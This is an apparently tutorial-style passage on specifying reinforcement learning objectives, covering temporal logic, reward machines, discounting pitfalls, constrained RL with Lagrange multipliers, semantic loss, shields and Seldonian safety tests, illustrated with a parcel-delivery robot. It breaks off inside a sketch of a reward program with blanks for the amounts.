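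Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state carries a penalty of r, and γ = 0.8. If p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the second action better. If p = 0.3, no value of r does. Being stuck forever amounts to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 bad steps after discounting, so the second action incurs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 bad steps on average, compared with one for the first. Raising r therefore makes the second action even worse relative to the first. The automaton's state solves this by providing one bit of memory, which allows the penalty to apply only to the first bad step.

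### Discounting can rank a gamble above a certain success

Adding memory does not fix every mismatch. The earlier example from the 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues, a choice between a gamble and a slow but certain route, needs no memory. Its four states are the start, the goal s₁, the waiting state s₂ and a dead end for failed gambles.

The gamble satisfies the formula ◇s₁ with probability 0.5. Waiting satisfies it with probability 1, because the chance of still being in s₂ after k steps is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

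With a reward of 1 for every step at s₁, staying there for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The gamble gets there one step later, half the time, so its value is

γ/(2(1 − γ)).

For the other route, let W be the value of being in s₂. After one step, the agent is at s₁ with probability ε and still in s₂ otherwise:

W = γ[ε/(1 − γ) + (1 − ε)W].

Solving for W gives γε/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)]. Reaching s₂ takes one step, so the waiting policy is worth γW. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, these formulas give the earlier values of 49.5 and 8.9.

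To see when this happens in general, divide both values by γ/(1 − γ). The gamble has the higher return if

1/2 > γε/(1 − γ + γε).

Multiplying out gives 1 − γ + γε > 2γε, or

ε < (1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1/99, so the worse policy gets the higher return if waiting succeeds less than once every 99 steps on average.

Discounting by γ has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ at every step. An agent in s₂ then reaches the goal before the run ends with probability γε/(1 − γ + γε), which is 9% for ε = 0.001. Without discounting, the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually, but because it takes so long, discounting values this success below a coin flip. The parcel robot also gave up certainty for speed when it took the ten-step route beside the puddle.

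A designer who knew ε could choose a discount factor γ above 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.9990 here. But in reinforcement learning the transition probabilities are unknown, and for any γ there is an ε small enough to reverse the ranking.

A more elaborate reward does not help either. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no single discounted reward, with values between 0 and 1 per step, works for "eventually reach the goal" under all transition probabilities. The result covers reward machines and rewards that depend on the whole history. Their proof uses a similar environment, where one action leads to the goal and the other to a waiting state.

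1. Suppose first that the direct action always succeeds and waiting never ends. The reward must then give the direct action a higher return, by some margin m.
2. Everything after step t can add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to a return. For a large enough t, that is less than half of m.
3. Now change the probabilities slightly, so that the direct action very occasionally fails and waiting has a tiny chance of ending at the goal at each step. The agent still almost certainly spends its first t steps waiting, so the two returns barely change.

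The direct action therefore keeps the higher return, but it now succeeds with probability just below 1, while waiting succeeds with probability 1. So the policy with the best return is not the best policy for the formula. The same proof works for "always" with small changes. The loss in success probability is tiny in this construction, but it is one half in the four-state example.

### No number of trials fixed in advance is enough

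An algorithm could directly maximise the probability of satisfying the formula instead of translating the formula into a reward. Ideally, a person would specify how close to the best policy the result should be and with what confidence, and the algorithm would calculate in advance how many steps of practice it needs. Such an algorithm is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, and the number of steps they need depends on the size of the environment, the accuracy and the confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

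Littman and colleagues pointed out in 2017 why formulas are harder. Suppose the agent must stay in a good state forever and can choose between two actions. At each step, one keeps it there with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.999999. Always choosing the first satisfies □good with certainty. Always choosing the second satisfies it with probability 0, since even a very rare failure happens eventually. Swapping the two per-step probabilities changes each by only one millionth but reverses the best choice. No finite number of trials is enough to distinguish 1 from a number just below it.

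In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) based a proof on this fragility for the objective "eventually reach the goal". They used two environments in which the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, action 2 leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second, the two actions are swapped. In either environment, an agent that always takes the action leading to the goal reaches it with probability 1, and an agent that always takes the other action never does.

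Suppose the agent practises for N steps.

1. With probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, it never sees a transition out of g. Its data then look the same in both environments, so it has no basis for choosing different policies.
2. Any policy eventually leaves g, and each way out leads to the goal in one environment and to the trap in the other. A policy's chances of success in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so it cannot be close to optimal in both. Choosing at random between the actions does not help.
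3. In at least one environment, then, an agent that has seen no way out ends up with a bad policy at least half the time. Its overall chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.

To keep that below δ, the agent needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), this comes to 161 steps if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of steps fixed in advance is enough for every p.

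This result does not apply to discounted rewards, because choosing the wrong action then loses almost no value. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, even the right action is worth only about 0.01% of the value of being at the goal. Discounting makes the problem learnable by giving slow successes almost no weight, which is also why it ranked the two policies wrongly in the four-state example.

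Yang and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn a formula with such a guarantee if and only if the formula's truth is settled after some fixed number of steps. For every other formula, one can label the states of a similar pair of environments so that the same argument applies. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for "eventually" and "always". Yang and colleagues then ran several published algorithms on the mirrored environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

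These are worst-case results, and an agent may still learn a particular delivery route quickly. The hard environments depend on an event so rare that the agent has never seen it. But instructions that say "never" are often about such events, and a robot that has stayed dry for a million steps could still get wet later.

### Deadlines, known probabilities and expiring operators

The simplest way to avoid both results is to add a deadline. If the robot has to deliver within 200 steps, every run can be judged correct or incorrect by step 200. The single end-of-run reward described earlier then represents the specification exactly, and PAC algorithms exist for this case. Time limits are clumsy to write in plain LTL, where "stay dry for 100 steps" becomes a formula with 100 terms. Specification languages with built-in time limits are more concise.

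A deadline can still change which policy is best. In the four-state example with ε = 0.001, waiting has only an 18% chance of success within 200 steps, so the gamble is better. Waiting becomes better when the deadline is 694 steps or more. Unlike a discount factor, "within 200 steps" is part of the instruction, so a person can read it and object to it.

Extra knowledge about the environment also helps. If every possible transition is guaranteed to have a probability of at least 0.01, the mirrored environments need only a limited number of samples. Brázdil and co-authors used such a bound in 2014 to get a guarantee for LTL, as Yang and colleagues describe. Other algorithms rely on knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. Someone has to supply that knowledge, and it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee the smallest probability of a wheel slipping. In 2019,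 Ashok and co-authors took a more modest approach, which fixes a time budget and reports whatever accuracy the algorithm has reached, though in the worst case the possible error is 1 and the report is worthless.

A third option is to weaken the formula. Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires at a random time. After every step in which the condition holds, "always" continues with probability μ and counts as satisfied with probability 1 − μ. With μ = 0.9, the robot has to keep the condition true for ten steps on average. An action that fails once in a thousand steps then satisfies "always" with a probability of about 0.99, compared with 0 under ordinary LTL. Small errors in the estimated probabilities now change the result only slightly, so an agent can learn from a finite sample.

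The drawback of geometric LTL is that "always" no longer requires a condition to hold forever. An expiring "eventually" behaves just like a discounted reward for reaching the goal, so the gamble still scores higher in the four-state example when μ is 0.99. Geometric LTL does keep the automaton's memory, so it can still penalise only the first bad step. Later work on discounted LTL by Alur and co-authors (2023) also gives more weight to early events and translates directly into discounted rewards.

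Several other algorithms keep the ordinary formula but use a discount factor or similar setting. As that setting nears a limit, the objective being optimized approaches what the formula means. According to the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues, Bozkurt and co-authors showed in 2020 that a suitable discount factor exists for any LTL formula, but it depends on the transition probabilities, just as the four-state example needed a γ above 1/(1 + ε).

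### Averaging rewards over an endless run

A designer can also keep rewards and drop discounting. If the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, the time it takes to reach the goal no longer matters. In the four-state example, waiting averages 1 and the gamble averages 0.5, which are their probabilities of success. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for every "eventually" and "always" formula. For "eventually", the reward machine gives 1 on every step after the agent first reaches the goal, and for "always", it gives 1 on every step until the first violation.

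They also found a formula for which it fails, □◇b, which requires b to be true infinitely often. Suppose the reward machine's only input is which propositions are true. It must give a higher average reward to a run in which b is always true than to one in which b is never true. But a run in which b is true once every million steps also satisfies the formula, and its average reward can be almost as low as that of a run without b. An action that leads to constant b with a probability slightly below 1 can therefore score higher than one that leads to occasional b with certainty.

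Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine that also sees the environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for every LTL formula and for the slightly wider class of properties that automata on infinite runs can recognise. In the simpler case where the possible transitions are known, but not their probabilities, one can find sets of states, with one action fixed for each state, that the agent can keep to forever while satisfying the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step only while the agent keeps to one such set, so within that set the agent earns the same whether b occurs rarely or often. The full proof does not require knowing which transitions are possible.

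The reward function still needs memory. The paper's example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once has the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, because a single trip doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. A machine that tracks whether the car has made zero, one or more than one visit can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

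The paper also gives an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy by approximately solving a series of discounted problems. This is consistent with the result about sample sizes, because the agent gets arbitrarily close to the best policy in the long run, but no one can be sure at any point that it has trained enough. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies average rewards to tasks such as monitoring or process control, where the agent learns from one unending run without resets.

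### SPECTRL: a smaller language for tasks that finish

For an errand that ends, most of this machinery is unnecessary. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced SPECTRL in 2019 as a specification language for such tasks. It has only four constructions:

- "achieve b": reach a state in which b is true.
- "φ ensuring b": carry out φ and keep b true throughout.
- "φ₁; φ₂": carry out φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂": carry out either one.

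The parcel errand becomes "(achieve at A; achieve at B) ensuring dry". A run satisfies this specification if some finite initial part of the run does, so the robot may get wet after the delivery. For the same reason, the language cannot express an endless patrol.

The 2019 algorithm translated the specification into a finite-state machine, similar to a reward machine, and trained one policy for the whole task. To make rewards less sparse, it measured how close each condition was to being true, such as the distance to a location. It still had difficulty when a specification offered a choice. Suppose a robot starts in the bottom-left room of a three-by-three grid of rooms. It has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. Walls block the direct route from the bottom-right room to the top-right room. Both intermediate rooms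 count equally under the specification, so an agent that first learns to reach the bottom-right room may get stuck there.

### DiRL: one policy per subtask and a search for the best route

DiRL, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) presented in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, separates planning the route from learning the movements. It first turns the specification into a graph. Each node is a region that the agent may have to reach, and each edge is a subtask, such as "get from the top-left room to the top-right room without touching the obstacle". The four constructions translate directly:

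- "achieve" creates an edge to a new region.
- "ensuring" adds a condition to every edge.
- A semicolon joins the end of one graph to the beginning of the next.
- "or" merges two graphs at their starting points.

The graph has at most one more node than the specification has operators.

DiRL then trains a separate neural network for each edge it needs and estimates from trial runs how often that network succeeds. If the success probability is P, the edge has a length of −log P. Adding the lengths along a route corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is the one most likely to succeed. DiRL can search for it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method.

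Suppose the trained policies reach the top-left room in 80% of runs and the bottom-right room in 95%. The negative logs of these success rates are 0.22 and 0.05. DiRL continues from the room with the lower value, the bottom-right one, and trains a policy to go from there to the top right. The walls make this hard, and the policy succeeds only 5% of the time, which brings the route's total to 3.05. The unexplored room with the lowest total is now the top-left one. A policy from there to the top right succeeds 90% of the time, for a total of 0.33. DiRL returns this route, which has a success rate of 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.

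DiRL trains each policy only when the search needs it, which saves effort and lets training start from the same states the policy will start from in use. A policy for the second leg has to start wherever the first leg ends, and that is unknown until the first policy exists. DiRL therefore runs the policies it has already trained, records where they arrive, and starts the next round of training from those states.

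Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that the whole task succeeds with at least the probability implied by the route's total weight, here 72%. The true probability can be higher because a run may satisfy the specification in another way. The theorem does not guarantee that DiRL finds the best route. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights, but an edge's success rate depends on where the previous policy leaves the agent. Since each policy maximises the success of its own edge, it may stop somewhere that makes the next edge harder, much as HRM's runner overshot its turning points.

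### DiRL's experiments and assumptions

The experiments compared DiRL with five other methods of the time: the 2019 SPECTRL algorithm; TLTL, which scores a run by how close it comes to satisfying a formula; the reward-machine methods QRM and HRM; and R-AVI, which also plans over regions. The team wrote the reward machines for QRM and HRM by hand, with distance-based rewards, and gave R-AVI the regions and graph that DiRL generated.

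In the nine-room building, most methods did reasonably well when the agent only had to reach either of two rooms. Planning mattered when the agent then had to continue to the top-right room, which made one of the two choices a trap. Every method except DiRL and R-AVI failed this task, and R-AVI also failed when obstacles were added.

The longer tasks took place in a building with 16 rooms. In each segment, the agent had to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle by way of one of the other two corners. The five tasks ranged from half a segment to four segments. DiRL learned all five, including in a version of the building with many blocked doors. None of the other methods got beyond one segment. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph, because it trains each edge at most once. Results were averages over ten runs.

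The last test used a simulated robot arm with a 25-number state. In the pick-and-place task, the arm had to move its gripper to a block, grasp it, lift it and carry it to a target. A harder version offered a choice between two pairs of target positions. DiRL learned both versions, and the other methods were ineffective. According to the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues, training for pick-and-place takes fewer than 400,000 samples.

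The comparison was careful in some respects. The other methods got longer runs to give them time to finish the whole task, and R-AVI's score counted reaching the final region even if the agent had broken a rule on the way. But DiRL could restart training from any state it had already visited. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would have to return to that state each time. The team suggests getting it there by running the policies learned so far, which would add to the number of steps.

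DiRL also needs a way to determine whether each condition is true in any given state, which is the labelling problem again, and its distance-based rewards need a measure of how close the condition is to being true. It also follows the same route from everywhere in a region. If the robot could enter a large hall at either end, the best next room might depend on which end it used, but DiRL would send it to the same room either way.

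### From one task to a family of tasks

DiRL learns one specification at a time. Much of the work on reusing what an agent has learned, including LTL2Action (2021) and the more recent DeepLTL, deals with new formulas made from familiar parts. For example, an agent that has learned to reach A, B and C is told to visit them in a new order.

*Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks whose parts change in a regular way. Its main example is a two-jointed arm that moves a tower of eight blocks to a new place. Moving each block is a separate task with the same SPECTRL structure, but the arm picks up each block one level lower than the last and puts it down one level higher.

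GenRL builds the same graph of subtasks as DiRL. For each edge, it learns a network for the first task and a rule that turns the network for one task into the network for the next. In the experiments, the rule multiplied every weight in the network by a learned factor and added a learned constant. Applying the rule five times to the first network gives a policy for the sixth task without further training. Where the graph branches, GenRL also learns which tasks should take which branch. For example, it might learn to go through the first region for tasks 0 to 4 and through the second after that.

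A task counted as solved if the policy satisfied its specification in more than 90% of 1,000 trial runs. After training on the top four blocks, GenRL could also move the bottom four, which none of the four alternatives could do. In a navigation test, the ten training tasks had different starting points but the same goal. GenRL solved all ten and another ten it had not seen, while the best alternative solved three of the unseen tasks. With an obstacle in the way, GenRL solved ten unseen tasks and the best alternative solved one.

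In one test, GenRL did worse than PSMP, an earlier method that uses a known model of the environment to learn a single policy for all the tasks. The start and the goal moved together, so the same movement worked every time, and GenRL solved four unseen tasks while PSMP solved eight. If the tasks hardly differ, adapting the policy can only introduce errors. These errors may also build up, since each new policy depends on the one before. Multiplying a weight by 1.1 seven times nearly doubles it, so success on the next few tasks is weak evidence of success on the fiftieth. Subramanian and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee and report that GenRL works best when states and actions have few dimensions. They add that writing an accurate specification still takes considerable effort, though usually less than designing a reward.

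## Rules added to the loss as penalties and constraints

No algorithm is guaranteed to learn "never touch a wet floor" from a fixed amount of practice, but a person may accept a weaker rule, such as "touch a wet floor in at most 1% of steps". The weaker rule is a constraint, which sets a threshold that a measured quantity must not exceed. A more common approach is a penalty, which subtracts a fixed weight from the reward for every step in which the agent touches a wet floor. Both methods add a term to the loss, but people can usually specify the threshold and rarely know what weight to use.

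### Guessing the weight

The robot again chooses between the short way of ten steps, one of them wet, and the dry way of 50 steps. With the same delivery reward and discount factor as before but no penalty, the short way is worth 9.14 and the dry way 6.11. Each unit of penalty weight lowers the value of the short way by 0.96, so the two are equal at a weight of about 3.15. At lower weights the robot always takes the short way, where 10% of its steps are wet, and at higher weights it always takes the dry way.

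Someone writing down the rule is unlikely to think of 3.15, because the number depends on the delivery reward, the discount factor and the length of both routes, and it changes if the depot moves. The limit "at most 1% of steps" means the same thing wherever the depot is.

If the robot takes the short way on a share q of its deliveries, then q/(50 − 40q) of its steps are wet, which reaches 1% when q is about 0.36. The best policy within the limit therefore picks a route at random and crosses the water on about 36% of deliveries, so a limit of 1% of steps can be much looser than it sounds. Under a fixed weight, this mixture can at best tie with the two pure routes, so no fixed weight singles it out.

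In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against using fixed penalty weights for non-negotiable requirements. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a method that adjusts the weight during training, 15 did. They concede that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight. They also argue that constraints make developers more accountable, because loosening a threshold visibly relaxes the rule, while lowering a weight can seem like ordinary tuning. They still recommend penalties for preferences with no clear limit.

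### The Lagrangian and its multipliers

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions Cₖ to the ordinary model, each with a limit dₖ. The agent should find a policy π that maximises the expected return J_R(π) while keeping every expected cost J_Cₖ(π) at or below dₖ.

The standard method gives each constraint an adjustable weight λₖ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combines everything in one function, the Lagrangian:

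L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σₖ λₖ (J_Cₖ(π) − dₖ).

Each bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds a limit. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest L when the multipliers are chosen to minimise L. If a policy breaks a limit, the bracket for that limit is positive, and increasing its multiplier can lower L without bound. If a policy respects every limit, no bracket is positive, so L is lowest when the multipliers are zero, which leaves J_R(π). The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that respect every limit.

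In practice, training alternates between two steps:

- **Policy.** With the multipliers held fixed, the limits dₖ are constants. Any ordinary algorithm can then maximise the reward R − Σₖ λₖCₖ.
- **Multipliers.** The slope of L with respect to λₖ is −(J_Cₖ(π) − dₖ). A downhill step of size η gives λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(J_Cₖ(π) − dₖ)).

The penalty on a limit rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy is strictly within it. Setting η to zero keeps the penalty fixed.

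### Two updates for the parcel robot

Suppose the multiplier for wet steps starts at 2, the designer's original penalty, and η is 20. The constraint limits the share of wet steps to 0.01. Suppose also that the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier before each update.

1. At λ = 2, the robot takes the short way and 10% of its steps are wet. The new multiplier is 2 + 20 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 3.8.
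2. At λ = 3.8, the dry way is better and no steps are wet. The new multiplier is 3.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.01) = 3.6.

The multiplier keeps falling by 0.2 per update until it reaches 3.0, where the short, wet route becomes the better choice again, and the next update raises the multiplier to 4.8. From then on, the robot takes the wet route in one round out of ten and the dry route in the other nine. The average over training is exactly 1%, but each individual policy either exceeds the limit tenfold or leaves the whole allowance unused.

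Real training has the same problem in a milder form. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the usual update resembles a controller that reacts only to accumulated error, and so overshoots. They add one term for the size of the current violation and another for its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, so oscillation was still a research problem six years later. This method was also tested only in simulation.

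### Direct Behavior Specification

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning aims at safety. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) uses it to let game designers specify how a character should behave. The study was done partly at the game company Ubisoft and is also a chapter of Roy's thesis. It makes three changes to the standard method.

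The first is to allow only costs that are 1 when a named event happens and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps in which the event happens, so a designer can state the limit as a percentage. With arbitrary costs, other researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a sensible range of limits.

The second change keeps the multipliers from growing without bound. Each constraint has a parameter zₖ, and its multiplier is a share of a fixed total:

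λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)),

where a₀ belongs to the main reward, which receives whatever share is left. To test this, the team gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty grew until learning collapsed. With normalised ones, learning stayed stable.

Normalisation can leave the main reward with too little weight. With five rules and all parameters equal, the main reward has a weight of one sixth. If one rule's parameter then rises by 5, that rule has 97% of the total weight and the main reward has less than 1%. The third change, the bootstrap constraint, therefore adds success to the list of rules, for example "reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes". The main reward is then weighted by the larger of its own weight and the success rule's multiplier. While the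 agent fails to meet the success rule, the weight on the task can grow as it would for any other broken rule.

#### The experiments

In the Arena environment, an agent had to reach a green tile. Five rules limited the share of steps in which it could be off the ground (40%), look away from a marker (10%), be in lava (1%), exceed the speed limit (1%) or be low on energy (1%). The agent's observations included how often it had broken each rule so far in the episode.

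The team first tried weighting the rules by hand, with seven possible weights per rule. With the marker rule alone, every weight produced an agent that obeyed the rule, and many of these agents also did the task well. With two rules, only 2 of 49 training runs produced an agent that obeyed both and did the task well. With three rules, none of the 343 runs produced such an agent, after more than a billion training steps in total.

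The constrained method worked when given any one of the five rules. With all five at once, it learned to obey them but failed the task entirely, because almost any move towards the goal broke a rule. Adding the success rule fixed this, and the full bootstrap constraint made learning much faster. In OpenWorld, a far larger map with buildings, mountains and jump-pads, an agent learned to navigate under four rules in up to 50 million steps, with the required success rate lowered to 80%.

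The comparison somewhat disadvantages hand-weighting. A coarse grid can miss good weights, Roy and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would search more cleverly, and each grid run had 3 million steps while the five-rule agents had 10 million. But the drop from many successes to 2 in 49 to none is what one would expect if each new rule shrinks the set of good weights. The constrained method also has settings to tune. In early trials, updating the multipliers very often with data from older policies made them overshoot.

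### Stated limits in 2025 and 2026

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes a robot's task using only constraints, with no main reward, and the algorithm tunes the constraints' weights. The robot learned to reach an upright pose, which policies trained on several hand-designed rewards failed to do. The paper does not rule out that another reward could have worked.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to GRPO, a popular algorithm for fine-tuning large models. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward lies above the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Adding the reward and the costs, weighted by their multipliers, before this division distorts the intended weights. The cost for a rule that the model breaks 1% of the time has a standard deviation of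 about 0.1, and the cost for one it breaks half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so with equal multipliers the second gets five times the weight. The method therefore standardises the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers.

The method was tested on a vision-language model that plans a car's path. The constraints allowed each of three rules to be broken in at most 1% of scenes: no at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, and driving in the right direction. The table gives scores on the real scenes of a difficult test set, where 1 is best.

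| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Direction | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights* | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights tuned by hand* | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Reward of 0 after any violation | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.721 | 0.737 |
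| Constrained GRPO | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

*With each component standardised separately.

Training with fixed weights made the model worse than its starting point, because it made more progress by breaking rules. Cancelling the reward for any violation did not help either, because one violation then earned the same zero as several. The constrained versions did best overall but missed their targets. Constrained GRPO left the drivable area in about 7% of scenes, seven times the stated limit, and in 17% of scenes in a second, synthetic set. On that second set, PPO, an older algorithm that also learns to predict future reward, did slightly better overall with the same limits. Ramirez and colleagues warn that meeting a limit on the training data does not ensure meeting it on new data.

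### Semantic loss

The constraints described so far count events after they happen. A semantic loss uses a network's output probabilities, so it can correct the network before it breaks any rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines this loss for any rule in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It treats each output as the probability that an independent yes-or-no variable is true. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the variables together satisfy the rule.

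Take the rule "exactly one of three is true" and outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy it:

- Only the first: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504.
- Only the second: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054.
- Only the third: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024.

The probabilities of the assignments that satisfy the rule add up to 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. If the outputs move to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.20. Outputs of 0, 0 and 1 would give a loss of zero even if the first option were the right answer, because the loss measures only how well the outputs satisfy the rule. Two formulas with the same meaning always give the same loss, but many other ways of turning logic into numbers don't guarantee this.

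Listing the combinations is impractical for long rules, so Xu and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the same probability. They then multiply the rule's loss by a fixed weight, which someone has to choose, and add it to the ordinary loss.

In one experiment, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of answers that formed a valid path from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct from 6% to 29%. Even with the loss, 30% of answers did not form a valid path, although the designers had written that rule down in full.

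### Semantic loss on a policy

A policy that picks one action at a time automatically satisfies an "exactly one" rule, so a useful rule has to relate actions to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) does this using a small logic program with rules such as "driving into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time". The method uses this program and the sensor readings to compute the probability that each action is safe.

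Suppose the parcel robot's policy gives stepping ahead a probability of 0.5, its sensor gives an 80% chance that the tile ahead is wet, and all other moves are safe. Its next step is then safe with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6. A "shield" rescales the policy by multiplying each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe, then dividing by 0.6. The probability of stepping ahead falls from 0.5 to 0.17, and overall safety rises to 0.87. The method also adds −ln 0.87, or about 0.14, times a weight α to the loss, which trains the network to produce policies that need less correction.

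In two grid games and a car-racing game, agents trained this way broke the rules about 50% less often than PPO agents without safety information, with similar or slightly higher returns. Most of this reduction cannot be credited to the semantic loss. With accurate sensors, the shield and loss together had 11% fewer violations than the shield alone and 25% fewer than the loss alone. The loss did better than the shield only in car racing, probably because the sensors did not account for the car's momentum, so the shield allowed moves that ended on the grass.

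The weight α again needed tuning. Values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best, and higher values led to more violations and lower returns. Looking more steps ahead reduced violations, but the computation required grew quickly. The compiled circuit grew from 116 elements for one step to 373,676 for four, and the time for a single evaluation rose from 0.01 seconds to 27 seconds. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) adapts the same penalty to the probability of staying safe over multiple future steps.

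### What a limit on the average permits

An agent can meet a limit on average violations and still be unsafe for an entire run. If a robot makes 100 trips of 100 steps, spends one whole trip in water and stays dry on the rest, only 1% of its steps are wet, so it meets a 1% limit. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained with multipliers on a simulated double pendulum met the limit on average by being careful from some starting positions and ignoring safety from others.

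Their alternative sets a budget for every run. The state includes how much of the budget remains, and once it runs out, each further step incurs a large fixed penalty. The agent can take more risks while it has budget left, much as the extra bit let the parcel robot behave differently once it was carrying something. In theory, an infinite penalty would make violations impossible wherever a safe policy exists, but very large penalties caused numerical trouble in practice, and a few runs in the harder environments still went over budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

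### A test before the policy is accepted

Multipliers and semantic losses influence training, but neither stops a developer from using a policy that breaks the rule. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build that check into the algorithm. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated risk δ. An algorithm a that receives data D is "Seldonian", a name taken from a fictional character, if

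Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test. It uses the second part to run the test, which calculates how bad g could be for that candidate at the required confidence. If the result is acceptable, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

The amount of data needed depends on which statistical bound is used. Suppose we want 95% confidence that the parcel robot touches water in at most 1% of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the failure rate observed in n runs, where δ is 0.05 here. Even with no failures, the margin only shrinks to 1% after about 15,000 runs. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs only 299 runs without a failure, because a robot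 that touches water in more than 1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of avoiding it in all 299.

Their reinforcement-learning example adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, using records from the existing dosing policy. The rule was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common. A similar algorithm without the test often proposed policies that broke this rule, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

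The rule in this example constrained an average over days, so the test did not rule out a single very bad day. A user who cares about such days has to define g to reflect them, for instance by counting every day with a dangerous episode. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework does not cover undesirable behaviour that the user never thought of.

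## Reward functions written as programs

A reward function is usually a piece of code, and its author has to decide which events to reward or penalise and by how much. People often know which events matter but not the right amounts, as with the parcel robot's penalty for wet tiles. An engineer can therefore leave the amounts blank in the program and let an algorithm infer them from an expert's behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write entire reward programs, and have tested these programs by using them to train agents.

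### A sketch with blanks for the amounts

Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, ask an engineer for a partial reward program and a list of constraints on its blanks. A version for the parcel errand could look like this:

```
reward for the latest step, given the run so far:
    delivers the parcel to B        ?1
    picks up the parcel             ?2
    drops the parcel before B       ?3
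    enters a wet tile               ?4
    anything else                   0

constraints:
    ?2 <= ?1          delivery earns the most
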